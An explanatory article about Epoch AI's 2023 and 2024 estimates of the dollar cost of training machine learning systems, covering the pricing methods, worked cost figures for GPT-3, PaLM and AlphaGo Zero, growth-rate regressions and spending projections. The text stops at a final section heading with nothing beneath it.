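# Epoch's 2023 estimate of how fast the dollar cost of training AI models grows

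## How the 2023 report put a dollar figure on a training run

Training a machine learning system means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. Developers do this on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and training the largest systems takes thousands of chips running for weeks. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A developer's paper often contains enough detail for an outsider to estimate the FLOP, but it rarely includes the cost in dollars.

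In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023), Ben Cottier, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, used public information to estimate the cost of training 124 notable systems published between 2009 and 2022. He then used these estimates to measure how fast spending had grown. Epoch AI now refers readers to a successor study by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), which prices the hardware differently.

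Researchers already had good data on FLOP, which track what a system can do fairly well. But FLOP are a poor guide to spending because chips improve, so the same amount of arithmetic cost far less in 2022 than in 2012. A dollar figure shows how much a developer was willing to spend on a run and who else could have afforded it. Cottier wanted this information for forecasting. If AI progress depends partly on spending, the spending trend helps predict the pace of progress and which organisations could pay for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

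### What the figure covers

Cottier priced only the final training run, the one that produced the published model. He left out:

- experiments and failed runs
- the computing that goes into collecting and cleaning training data
- the pay of researchers, engineers and managers
- the upkeep of hardware and software
- later fine-tuning for particular products
- the computing needed to serve the model to users

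The 2023 report's main calculation counts only the cost of the chips used in the final training run. It excludes electricity, network switches and cables, which the report considers later when estimating its errors. All amounts are in 2020 US dollars because the chip price data was already adjusted for inflation to that year.

### From arithmetic to dollars

The obvious way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. If the developer rents its chips, the hourly price is what the cloud provider charges. If it owns them, the hourly price comes from amortizing the purchase, which means dividing the purchase price by the hours a chip works before the developer replaces it.

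Occasionally a developer publishes what this formula needs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, gives 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) note in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. That comes to $1.98M. But most papers give neither the number of chips nor the hours. When Cottier searched the publications behind his 124 systems, he found that only 78 named their hardware at all. (He spent about two minutes on each, and skipped the search for the last 30.)

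Every one of the 124 did have an estimate of its training compute, the total FLOP of the run, in a public database. So he started from there:

hardware cost = training compute ÷ FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar = price-performance × utilization rate × hardware life

price-performance = peak speed of the chip ÷ its purchase price

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying it by the chip's working life in seconds gives the number of operations a dollar would buy if the chip always ran at top speed. In practice, every chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The utilization rate is the share of the theoretical peak speed that training achieves.

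Cottier fixed two of these quantities for every system. He set utilization at 35%, halfway between the 30% that an earlier guide recommended for large language models and the 40% it recommended for everything else. He set hardware life at two years, following a 2020 forecast of transformative AI by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He counted those two years as 17,520 hours of continuous use, so the formula doesn't account for idle time. A chip that is idle for a third of its life costs 50% more per hour of use.

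The FLOP estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. Cottier treated them as exact when he calculated a cost and accounted for the uncertainty afterwards.

### Two ways to price the chip

That leaves price-performance, which Cottier estimated in two ways.

Method 1 ignores which chip a developer used. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a trend to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. Cottier took the value of that trend line on the day a system was published and used it as the system's price-performance. This works for all 124 systems. It is also plainly unrealistic, because developers buy chips months or years before they publish, and they buy a particular model and not an average one. The average hides some variety too: the doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine learning research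 and 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. (For AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI has since measured a doubling time of 1.7 years, but that is too late to affect these estimates.)

Method 2 uses the peak speed and price of the GPU each system actually used. Cottier could apply it to 48 systems, all of them run on NVIDIA hardware. At least 25 others ran on Google's TPUs, for which he had no price data, so many of Google's and DeepMind's largest systems appear only under Method 1.

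Method 2 gives costs about twice as high as Method 1 on average. To find out why, Cottier priced the same 48 systems both ways. The estimates grew at the same rate and differed by a roughly constant factor, equivalent to shifting the trend line by seven months. Most of the difference comes from the kind of GPU. The 470 GPU models include consumer cards made for video games, and systems that ran on those cards sit close to the line. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs delivered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the line predicts, though the gap was smaller for the newer V100 and A100.

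Cottier had two guesses about this premium. One was that NVIDIA may set a high price because it expects large customers to bargain. The other was that data-centre chips exchange data with one another much faster, which matters a great deal when thousands of them train one model but isn't counted in FLOP/s per dollar. He considered Method 2 more accurate for any single system. That seems right, since it uses the price of the chip the system was trained on. However, those prices come from press reports and expert estimates, because NVIDIA does not publish prices for data-centre GPUs.

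### GPT-3 worked through

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a good test case because several people have estimated what it cost to train. Training it took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on V100 GPUs.

Cottier put the price of a V100 at $9,030, or $0.52 an hour over 17,520 hours. NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 112 trillion FLOP/s for one version of the chip, and 35% of that is about 39 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a single V100 would need 8 billion seconds, or 2.2 million hours, to do the arithmetic. At $0.52 an hour, that comes to roughly $1.15M, which matches the $1.1M that Cottier reports for Method 2. Method 1 gives $0.7M because speed per dollar on the mid-2020 trend line is about 1.6 times that of the V100.

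The figure most people quoted at the time, $4.6M, comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* by Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed that a V100 would run at 28 TFLOP/s, twice its speed at ordinary 32-bit precision, and doubted that training would get near the 112 TFLOP/s that the chip's special matrix circuits could reach in theory. At 28 TFLOP/s, the job takes 355 years on one GPU, or 3.1 million hours, which Li priced at $1.50 each. Li's total is about four times Cottier's because the hourly price is 2.9 times higher and the assumed speed is 1.4 times lower.

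Li was closer on speed. Patterson, Gonzalez, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published OpenAI's own measurements, which showed that 10,000 V100s ran for 14.8 days at an average of 24.6 TFLOP/s each, about 20% of what they gave as the chip's peak, 125 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives 3.55 million GPU-hours.

| Estimate for GPT-3 | Speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Total |
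|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, Method 2 | 39 | 2.2 million | $0.52 | $1.1M |
| Li | 28 | 3.1 million | $1.50 | $4.6M |
| Measured run at Cottier's hourly price | 24.6 | 3.55 million | $0.52 | $1.8M |
| Measured run at Li's hourly price | 24.6 | 3.55 million | $1.50 | $5.3M |

Cottier cited the 20% figure when he set his error bars, but he used 35% for every system. That choice alone makes his estimate for GPT-3 about 40% too low.

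The hourly price is harder to settle. Cottier described Li's $1.50 as an on-demand rate, the price of renting by the hour with no commitment, and argued that it must be well above what a large developer pays. Li called it the lowest three-year reserved price available, which would already include much of the usual discount. Neither knew the terms on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre.

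The same two divisions are a quick check on any published training cost. Dividing FLOP by chip-seconds gives the implied speed per chip. If that is much above half of the chip's peak, something is probably wrong, because the highest rate Cottier found for an actual notable system was 56.5% of peak, for Google's LaMDA. Dividing dollars by chip-hours gives the price per chip-hour. A price near the chip's purchase price per hour of its life means the estimate is an owner's cost, while one near a cloud provider's list price means it is what an outsider would pay to repeat the run.

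Cottier also based the decision to leave out electricity on GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues put the energy for the run at 1,287 megawatt-hours, including cooling and other overheads. At the average US price in 2020, about $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $167,000, or 24% of the Method 1 hardware cost and 15% of the Method 2 cost. Cottier used a round figure of 20% and assumed that the share was similar for other systems.

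### PaLM and AlphaGo Zero

Other people's estimates for two Google systems were much further from his. For PaLM, a large language model that Google published in 2022, Cottier had only Method 1, which gave $3.2M. The researcher Lennart Heim had published three figures:

- $17M, from the hours PaLM ran on Google's TPUs and the cloud price of those TPUs
- $23.1M, from PaLM's training compute and the same kind of cloud price
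- $9.2M, from the cost of renting NVIDIA A100s from Lambda for the job instead

The three cost estimates differ by up to a factor of 2.5, although all of them use cloud prices and Google had published a description of the hardware used for the training run.

Cottier thought all of these figures were at least double what Google paid. Cloud prices include the provider's profit, but Google trained PaLM in its own data centre in Oklahoma. In August 2022 Google Cloud took 37% off the TPU price for customers who committed to one year and 55% off for three years. Presumably it still made money at 55% off, which suggests that the full price included a large profit. Applying the larger discount to the $23.1M figure gives $10.4M, still more than three times Cottier's estimate. Later evidence supports his view of the profit margins. For their 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers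 for quotes and found that real prices could be substantially below the published ones. Their estimates based on cloud prices were also about twice as high, on average, as those based on the cost of owning the hardware.

The gap between estimates is widest for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned without using human games. Method 1 gives $1.5M, while a widely read blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), gives $35M. DeepMind had not said how many machines played the practice games, so the post's estimate is based on the speed of play. In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself at 0.4 seconds a move, which at about 211 moves a game implies 6,380 TPUs. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, that run would cost about $3M. The main run lasted 40 days and used 29 million games and a network twice as deep. Scaling up for the extra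 games and the deeper network gives $35M. The post presents this as the cost for an outsider to repeat the experiment, and notes that the rental price probably includes a substantial profit margin.

A 2017 article in *Wired* also gave $35M, perhaps by coincidence, as the most that the hardware behind the program had cost the company. Cottier read this as the purchase price of the chips. He reasoned that DeepMind must have used them for other work of comparable size, and concluded that the run cost "at least half" of $35M, or about $17M. His reasoning actually implies at most half, since the more other work the chips did, the smaller AlphaGo Zero's share of the cost. But he accepted that $1.5M was probably too low for this system, and he seems right. His formula assumes the price of computation on an average GPU, and DeepMind was using new chips that rented for about 20 times as much per hour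 as a GPU on the same cloud.

### Adding up the errors

Cottier then listed every reason he could think of why Method 2 might be wrong on average, and put a number on each.

| Source of error in Method 2 | Cottier's reasoning | Effect on the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large buyers pay less than reported prices | Half price, for the 77% of systems with industry involvement | × 0.61 |
| Chips get cheaper after release | A 25% fall by the time of a typical run | × 0.75 |
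| Some developers rent from a cloud provider | Three times the cost, for one system in five | × 1.4 |
| Electricity | The GPT-3 example | × 1.2 |
| Switches, cables and other equipment | A guess, anchored to electricity | × 1.2 |

The two factors that lower the cost multiply to 0.46 and the three that raise it multiply to 2.0, so together they almost cancel. Cottier wrote that this surprised him and that he had not adjusted the numbers to make them cancel. Several of the numbers are uncertain. For example, the 25% fall is the average of 43%, which the general trend in price-performance implies, and 7%, the actual average change across six NVIDIA GPUs in their first two years on sale. Cottier called the half-price discount an "intuitive guess".

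His independent view was that Method 2 is about right on average. But he also gave some weight to other people's estimates, which were much higher than his, so his final view was that true costs were about twice what Method 2 gives. He based the factor of two on PaLM alone. He doubled his own $3.2M estimate to bring it up to the level of Method 2, divided the discounted $10.4M by the result to get 1.6, and rounded up.

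One system is weak evidence for correcting a whole dataset, and the other evidence is mixed. The correction works well for GPT-3. Doubling the Method 2 figure gives $2.2M, and pricing the measured run at Cottier's own hourly rate, plus electricity, gives about $2.0M. For PaLM itself, doubling may be too much. It raises the estimate to about $13M, close to the figure of more than $12M in Stanford's 2024 AI Index, which Silicon Republic covered in *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns*. But the AI Index used cloud prices. If those are about twice the cost of ownership, Google's own cost was nearer $6M, which was Cottier's estimate before the final doubling.

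The uncertainty in any single system's cost is much larger than these differences. Cottier gave the chip price, the FLOP estimate and the hardware life each a 90% range of half to double his central value, let utilization vary from 10% to 60%, and drew 10,000 random combinations. The middle 90% of the results ran from 0.2 to 5 times the Method 2 estimate, or 0.4 to 10 times that estimate after the doubling. For GPT-3, this gives a range of about $0.4M to $11M, which includes every total in the table above. For AlphaGo Zero, doubling the Method 1 figure to make it comparable gives a range of $1.2M to $30M, which still excludes the blog post's $35M.

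## How the report fitted a growth rate and projected future costs

Cottier trusted his growth rates more than his dollar figures because growth depends only on how costs compare from one year to the next. An error that multiplies every cost by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If every estimate in the dataset were half the true cost, for example, the growth rate would still be right.

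To measure growth, he fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each system's cost against its publication date (a log-linear regression). The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year. With a slope of *g*, cost grows by a factor of 10^*g* each year and doubles every 0.301/*g* years. Under Method 1, the line for all 124 systems rises from two cents in June 2009 to $80,000 in July 2022.

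Cottier estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program drew 124 systems at random from the list of 124, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to that sample. It repeated this 1,000 times. The mean of the 1,000 slopes is the estimate, and the range of the middle 90% is the confidence interval (CI). In each round, the program also multiplied each system's training compute by a random factor between a half and two, to reflect the uncertainty in the FLOP estimates. This moved the ends of the interval by at most 0.01, because independent errors in so many systems mostly cancel.

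| Sample | Growth (OOMs per year) | 90% CI | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, Method 1 (124 systems) | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 | 3.2 | 7 months |
| All systems, Method 2 (48 systems) | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.52 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| All systems, mixture of both methods | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.56 | 3.1 | 7 months |
| Large-scale systems, Method 1 (25 systems) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.6 | 18 months |

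Cottier's headline figure was the mixture, a weighted blend of the Method 1 and Method 2 results. The large-scale systems are those that used far more compute than others of their time. Method 2 also gave 0.2 for them, but that estimate was based on only six systems, and Cottier advised readers not to use it.

### Compute growth minus chip improvement

Method 1 divides training compute by FLOP per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, division becomes subtraction, so the growth rates subtract too:

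growth in cost = growth in compute − growth in price-performance

Earlier work had measured both numbers on the right. Epoch AI had found that price-performance grew by 0.12 OOMs per year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) had found that the compute used to train notable systems doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022, or 0.65 OOMs per year, which the paper rounds to 0.7. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.65 gives 0.53, almost the same as Cottier's 0.51. The difference is probably because Cottier added newer systems and kept some low-compute ones that the 2022 paper had excluded.

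Method 1 adds little independent evidence about dollar costs because, as Cottier pointed out, it is the compute trend with a small correction. The size of the correction hardly affects the result, which would have been 0.49 OOMs per year with the faster price-performance trend for GPUs common in machine learning and 0.53 with the slower trend for top GPUs. His fixed assumptions about utilization and hardware life also matter little unless the true values changed over time. Even if developers had doubled their utilization between 2009 and 2022, true growth would be only about 0.02 OOMs per year lower.

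Method 2 is a better test, but both methods give the same growth rate for the same 48 systems, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.44 comes from which systems are in the sample. This agreement is some evidence that the average price trend is good enough for measuring growth, at least for systems trained on NVIDIA hardware. The 0.49 therefore blends a result for the full sample with a result for part of it, rather than combining two independent measurements.

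### Other date ranges

Cottier repeated the regressions on shorter periods. He split the data at September 2015, around when the first large-scale systems appeared, and for Method 1 he also tried a start date just after the last of DeepMind's AlphaGo systems.

| Period | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2022 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) |
| 2009 to August 2015 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75) | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) |
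| September 2015 to 2022 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61) | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.55) |
| October 2017 to 2022 | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.80) | not estimated |

Method 1 gives fairly stable estimates, all between 0.44 and 0.58 orders of magnitude per year (2.8x to 3.8x per year), with overlapping intervals. Method 2 is much less stable, and its intervals for the early and late periods do not overlap. However, its early period contains only nine systems, and Cottier gave that result little weight.

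In the bottom two rows for Method 1, moving the start date from September 2015 to October 2017 removes 18 of 101 systems and raises the growth rate from 0.44 to 0.58. The difference is well within the error bars, but it shows how much a few expensive systems near the start of a period can flatten a trend. This effect is a serious problem in the large-scale sample, which has only 25 systems.

### Why the largest systems seemed to grow more slowly

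The growth rates for all systems and for large-scale systems cannot both hold for long. In mid-2022, the fitted line was at $80,000 for all systems and $1M for large-scale systems, a gap of 1.1 OOMs. The line for all systems rises by 0.51 OOMs per year and the line for large-scale systems by 0.2 to 0.25, so the gap would close in about four years. After that, the average notable system would cost more than the average large-scale one, which makes no sense because large-scale systems are by definition the largest of the notable systems.

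Cottier projected that at the start of 2030 the average notable system would cost $350M to train (90% CI $40M to $4B), while the average large-scale system would cost only $80M ($6M to $700M). He recognised the contradiction in large-scale systems costing less, and concluded that spending on the largest systems really had grown more slowly but that its future was more uncertain.

The estimated growth rate depends a lot on which systems are in the sample. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye on a chart, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. They settled on systems whose log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of them. Cottier used their list and added five newer systems, also chosen by eye: Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B, Parti and Minerva.

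The exact cut-off does not seem to explain the slow growth. When Sevilla and colleagues tried lower thresholds, which included up to 12 more systems, the doubling time for large-scale compute rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They still warned that the apparent slowdown "might be the result of noise".

The timing of the outliers matters more, because a very high point near the left end of a chart raises that end of the fitted line and makes the slope shallower. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, early in the large-scale period, at an estimated cost 3.7 OOMs above the trend line, or about 5,000 times the average for its date. PaLM, in 2022, was only 1.7 OOMs above the line, or about 50 times the average. Under Method 1, no system cost more than AlphaGo Zero's $1.5M for about four years, and by mid-2022 the record had reached only $3.27M. Measured from AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, growth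 was 0.07 OOMs per year, a doubling every four years. If AlphaGo Zero cost far more than $1.5M, as seems likely, growth since then was even slower.

In a related check, Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems that had set a new compute record. They found noticeably slower growth after 2015 when they included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Without those two, record compute doubled every 7.5 months, about the same as before 2016.

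Another reason to distrust the slope is that the large-scale period starts just after companies began training systems with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of other systems at the time. The regression therefore excludes that jump and measures only how fast spending grew from the higher level.

Cottier kept the AlphaGo systems among his most expensive systems because he expected the first transformative AI to be close to the most expensive system ever trained, and AlphaGo was a precedent for that. This is a good reason to expect an occasional run far above the trend, but a much weaker one for letting two Go programs have so much influence on the growth rate for language models. Epoch AI later changed its definition of frontier systems, partly because, as *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) describes, the two programs "single-handedly warp the trend".

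A real slowdown was still plausible in early 2023. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested several possible causes:

- the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022
- the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips
- limited budgets (OpenAI, for example, had reportedly received $500M in cloud credits from Microsoft, which had to cover all its experiments)
- large models that companies trained but never published

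*Summary of Scaling AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says that the compute of the largest models grew more slowly at the start of the 2020s than in the 2010s. But this slowdown doesn't explain why cost growth was as low as 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, which is largely explained by the AlphaGo systems.

### From Minerva to $233 billion

Cottier then asked when the most expensive training run would cost $233B, or 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2021. He took the 1% figure from Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI. He was very unsure where the real limit to spending lies, but thought this amount would be an important threshold. For comparison, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had total revenue of $258B in 2021.

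His starting point was Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics published at the end of June 2022. At $3.27M under Method 1, it was the most expensive system in his data. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The logarithm of $233B is 11.37, and the logarithm of $3.27M is 6.51.
2. The difference is 4.86 OOMs, so cost has to grow by a factor of about 71,000.
3. At 0.49 OOMs per year, this takes 9.9 years and ends in 2032.
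4. At 0.2 OOMs per year, it takes 24.3 years and ends in 2047.

The starting cost has little effect on the projected date. Doubling Minerva's cost brings the date forward by about seven months at the faster growth rate and 18 months at the slower one. The growth rate matters far more. Cottier's large-scale rate was about 0.24 before rounding, and using the unrounded rate would change the date from 2047 to 2043.

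Another problem with the 2032 date is that it starts from the cost of the most expensive system but applies the growth rate of the average one. This works only if costs grow as fast for the most expensive systems as for the rest, and Cottier's own large-scale result suggested that they had grown more slowly.

He treated both dates as naive extrapolations and gave two further forecasts based partly on judgement. The first, his "independent impression", was what he believed from the evidence he had examined himself. In the second, his "all-things-considered view", he gave more weight to other people's conclusions.

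| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth (OOMs per year) | Year cost reaches $233B | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-systems trend | $3.27M in mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Large-scale trend | $3.27M in mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035 to 2071 |
| Independent impression | $200M in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032 to 2065 |
| All-things-considered view | $380M in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033 to 2062 |

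The starting costs for 2025 are themselves very uncertain. The 90% interval is $29M to $800M for the independent impression and $55M to $1.5B for the all-things-considered view. The all-things-considered forecast starts at nearly twice the other, in line with Cottier's twofold correction.

Both forecasts imply that spending on the largest training run grows faster than the historical average until 2025, and much more slowly afterwards. With the corrections Cottier thought appropriate, Minerva cost about $6.5M on his independent impression and $13M on his all-things-considered view. Growing from $6.5M to the starting cost of $200M, or from $13M to $380M, means a thirtyfold increase in two and a half years, or about 0.6 OOMs per year.

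The projected dates are about a year later than a direct calculation gives. Cottier suspected that this came from the simulation he used to combine the uncertain inputs. Their intervals are also rough. When he put the full range of growth rates into the simulation, he got nonsensical results, such as waits of 100 years, so he substituted the upper and lower bounds by hand. He noted that this may have made the intervals too wide.

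### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Cottier's growth rates of 0.3 and 0.2 were his estimates of the constant rate that would best predict the cost of training a transformative system, whenever one arrives. He started by blending the all-systems and large-scale trends, which gave 0.39. At that rate, a run would cost $200B by about 2035. He thought the chance of this was more than 10% but not more than 50%, so he reduced the rate by 25% for his independent impression (0.3) and by 50% for his all-things-considered view (0.2). He described the size of these reductions as intuition.

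Two outside arguments persuaded him to go lower, the first of which was Cotra's. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system. She then projected when someone could afford it, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and a growing willingness to spend. She assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1B in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years (0.15 OOMs per year), up to a limit of 1% of the richest country's GDP.

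She expected the slowdown because beyond about $1B even well-funded labs would find it noticeably harder to raise money and justify spending it. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she got the two-year doubling time by estimating what companies would spend on a whole project and what share would go to the final run. This is a reasoned guess about how investors would behave, and there was no data on billion-dollar training runs to check it against.

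Cotra's starting point of $1B was much higher than Cottier's data implied. Growth of 0.5 OOMs per year from Minerva's cost gives about $60M by the start of 2025, less than a tenth of her figure. But her growth rate was close to his large-scale result, and he suggested that the slowdown she expected after 2025 might already have begun. That result is weak support, though, because it depends heavily on the AlphaGo systems.

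Cotra's assumptions put the $233B training run at around the end of 2040, and Cottier's all-things-considered view also puts it in 2040. This agreement is weak evidence for that date, because Cottier had halved his growth rate largely out of deference to Cotra.

The other argument came from Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown's CSET. They took a growth rate that OpenAI had published in 2018, when the compute of the largest models seemed to be doubling every 3.4 months. That is about 1.1 OOMs per year. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every four years, cost grows by about 1.0 OOM per year, twice Cottier's rate. They started from $450M at the end of 2021, and asked when a single training run would cost as much as the whole US economy produces in a year:

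- June 2026 if computing gets no cheaper
- November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubles every four years
- May 2027 if it doubles every two years

Falling prices therefore delay these costs by less than a year. Lohn and Musser projected them to show that the trend had to break within two or three years at most, not because they expected anyone to spend such sums. They thought the trend might already have broken.

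They were right on that point, but the argument has little bearing on the slower trend that Cottier measured. The $450M was the estimated cost of a hypothetical model. Lohn and Musser had extended OpenAI's trend line to the end of 2021, where it implied a model with about 275 times the compute of GPT-3, and priced that compute at Google's cloud rates. The trend line was already more than five times too high when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Cottier was 70% confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than $45M. When he wrote to Lohn and Musser, they said they had chosen the figure to make a point about sustainability, which doesn't depend much on the starting cost.

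With Minerva's cost and 0.49 OOMs per year instead, a training run would not cost as much as US GDP until about 2036. Cottier noted that this later date has quite different implications for when transformative AI might arrive and how governments might prepare for it. He still lowered his growth rate because of Lohn and Musser's conclusion, reasoning that spending close to US GDP on one run is implausible whatever the trend. That is true, but a ceiling only limits how high spending can go. Spending could triple every year until it nears the ceiling and then level off. Its average growth rate over several decades would then be low, even with no slowdown in the first ten years.

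Cottier expected the cost of large-scale systems to grow by more than 0.3 orders of magnitude per year for perhaps two to five years before transformative AI arrives, because he thought investment would speed up once AI had a clear effect on the economy, such as automating 1% of existing jobs. His figure of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year was therefore a long-run average and a poor guide to any particular few years. Growth has stayed fast so far, with the training compute of frontier language models rising about fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

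On 9 February 2023, nine days after publication, Cottier removed the extrapolations from his plots because he did not want to imply that they were reliable predictions. In his summary, he replaced his best guess about future growth with the year in which spending would reach $233B under different assumptions. He told one reader that the shaded bands on the plots had shown only the uncertainty in the fitted line, which was narrower than his uncertainty about the future.

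## How later estimates changed the method and the growth rate

In May 2024 Cottier and several co-authors from Epoch AI and Stanford replaced the 2023 estimate with a more detailed one, which they revised in February 2025. They looked only at frontier models, defined as those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. They started from 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and used 41 in their main result. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for cloud rental.

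### Charging a run for the value its chips lose

The 2023 formula started from training compute, in FLOP, and assumed that every system ran at 35% of its chips' peak speed. The new method starts from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Where developers had not published enough to work out the chip-hours, the authors divided the training compute by an estimate of the speed the chips achieved.

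The change can make a large difference for a single system. OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2, used about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, yet Epoch AI's list of training costs puts OpenAI Five at $4M and GPT-3 at $2M. A formula based on FLOP and a fixed utilization rate would have given OpenAI Five a much lower cost than GPT-3.

The authors also dropped the fixed two-year hardware life, under which a year of use cost half the chip's price regardless of the chip's age. They instead charge each training run for the market value its chips lose during the run. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones offer more speed for the money, so the authors set the rate of loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, the rate at which price-performance had improved for GPUs used in machine learning. At that rate, a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two.

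start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The first line gives a chip's value when training starts. The second line divides chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, to get chip-years, each of which costs 32% of the starting value (0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10). A chip loses only 28% over a full year, because the loss slows as the value shrinks, but most runs are too short for this to matter.

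The exact rate at which chips lose value also matters little. Costs fall by 15% on average at 0.10 orders of magnitude per year and rise by 10% at 0.18, but the growth rate barely changes in either case. The cost of a run still excludes the value that chips lose while they sit idle, which was also a weakness of the 2023 method.

### From chips to whole clusters

In 2023 Cottier priced only the chips and guessed that switches, cables and other equipment would add 20%, but this equipment roughly doubles the price of a chip. An NVIDIA server with eight GPUs cost between 1.54 and 1.69 times as much as eight separate GPUs. Networking between servers makes up about 19% of a cluster's total cost, which multiplies the price by another 1.23.

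The later estimate replaced the flat 20% for electricity with a calculation for each model. The calculation uses the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it draws in practice (75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs), the overhead for cooling, and the industrial electricity price in the year of publication. On average, chips make up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. The estimate still leaves out data-centre buildings, maintenance and interest on loans.

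For GPT-3, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. A V100 cost $11,458 in 2018. Its share of the server and the networking brings this to about $23,800.
2. By the study's rules for dating hardware and training, the run started about 1.7 years after the chips became available. By then they had kept 57% of their value, or $13,700 each.
3. The run took 3.55 million GPU-hours, or 405 chip-years. At 32% of $13,700 per chip-year, that comes to $1.8M.

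Adding electricity brings the total close to the $2M in Epoch AI's list. The hardware cost comes to $0.50 per GPU-hour, almost the same as Cottier's 2023 figure of $0.52. The added equipment and a higher chip price raise the hourly cost, while the slower write-off and the age of the chips lower it.

Google's TPUs needed a different approach because Google does not sell them. For each generation, the authors made a low estimate from the cost of manufacturing a comparable NVIDIA chip and a high estimate from the price of a GPU with the same performance, then took the geometric mean. For the fourth-generation TPU, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, and the mean was $5,176. The means for all earlier generations were also a little over $5,000.

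With TPUs priced this way, Epoch AI's list gives PaLM's cost as $3M, close to the $3.2M that Cottier first calculated in 2023, before his corrections raised it to about $13M. He had based his final doubling of all costs on PaLM alone, so the new figure weakens the case for that doubling. It isn't conclusive, because the 90% range for a model trained on TPUs runs from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. For GPUs the range is 0.3 to 4 times, only slightly narrower than in 2023. The new method uses better data, but the cost of any single run is still very uncertain.

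### Growth of 2.4x per year

Cottier and colleagues fitted the same kind of log-linear regression as the 2023 estimate and found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4x per year since 2016.

| Measure of cost | Factor per year (90% CI) | OOMs per year | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.9) | 0.38 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.7) | 0.47 | 22 |
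| Cloud price | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1) | 0.40 | 36 |
| Acquisition cost of the hardware | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.0) | 0.40 | 40 |

In the first version of the study, Cottier and colleagues used up to 45 models and already estimated the growth rate at 2.4x, with a 95% CI of 2.0x to 3.1x.

The cloud-price row is a cross-check that multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price, usually with a three-year commitment, so it needs no assumptions about depreciation, servers or electricity. The resulting costs are about twice the amortized costs on average, but they grow at nearly the same rate. Acquisition costs are one to two orders of magnitude above amortized costs, because a training run uses up only a small part of the hardware's value. Acquisition costs better indicate who can afford to enter the field, since a developer that owns its hardware has to buy all of it up front.

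The TPU estimates affect the growth rate, possibly because the study prices every generation of TPU at about $5,000. The GPU prices it used for comparison rose from $5,000 for a 2014 chip to $15,000 for a 2020 one. If each new TPU also cost Google more than the last, the true rate is above 2.4x.

### Why the 2023 trend for the largest systems was so flat

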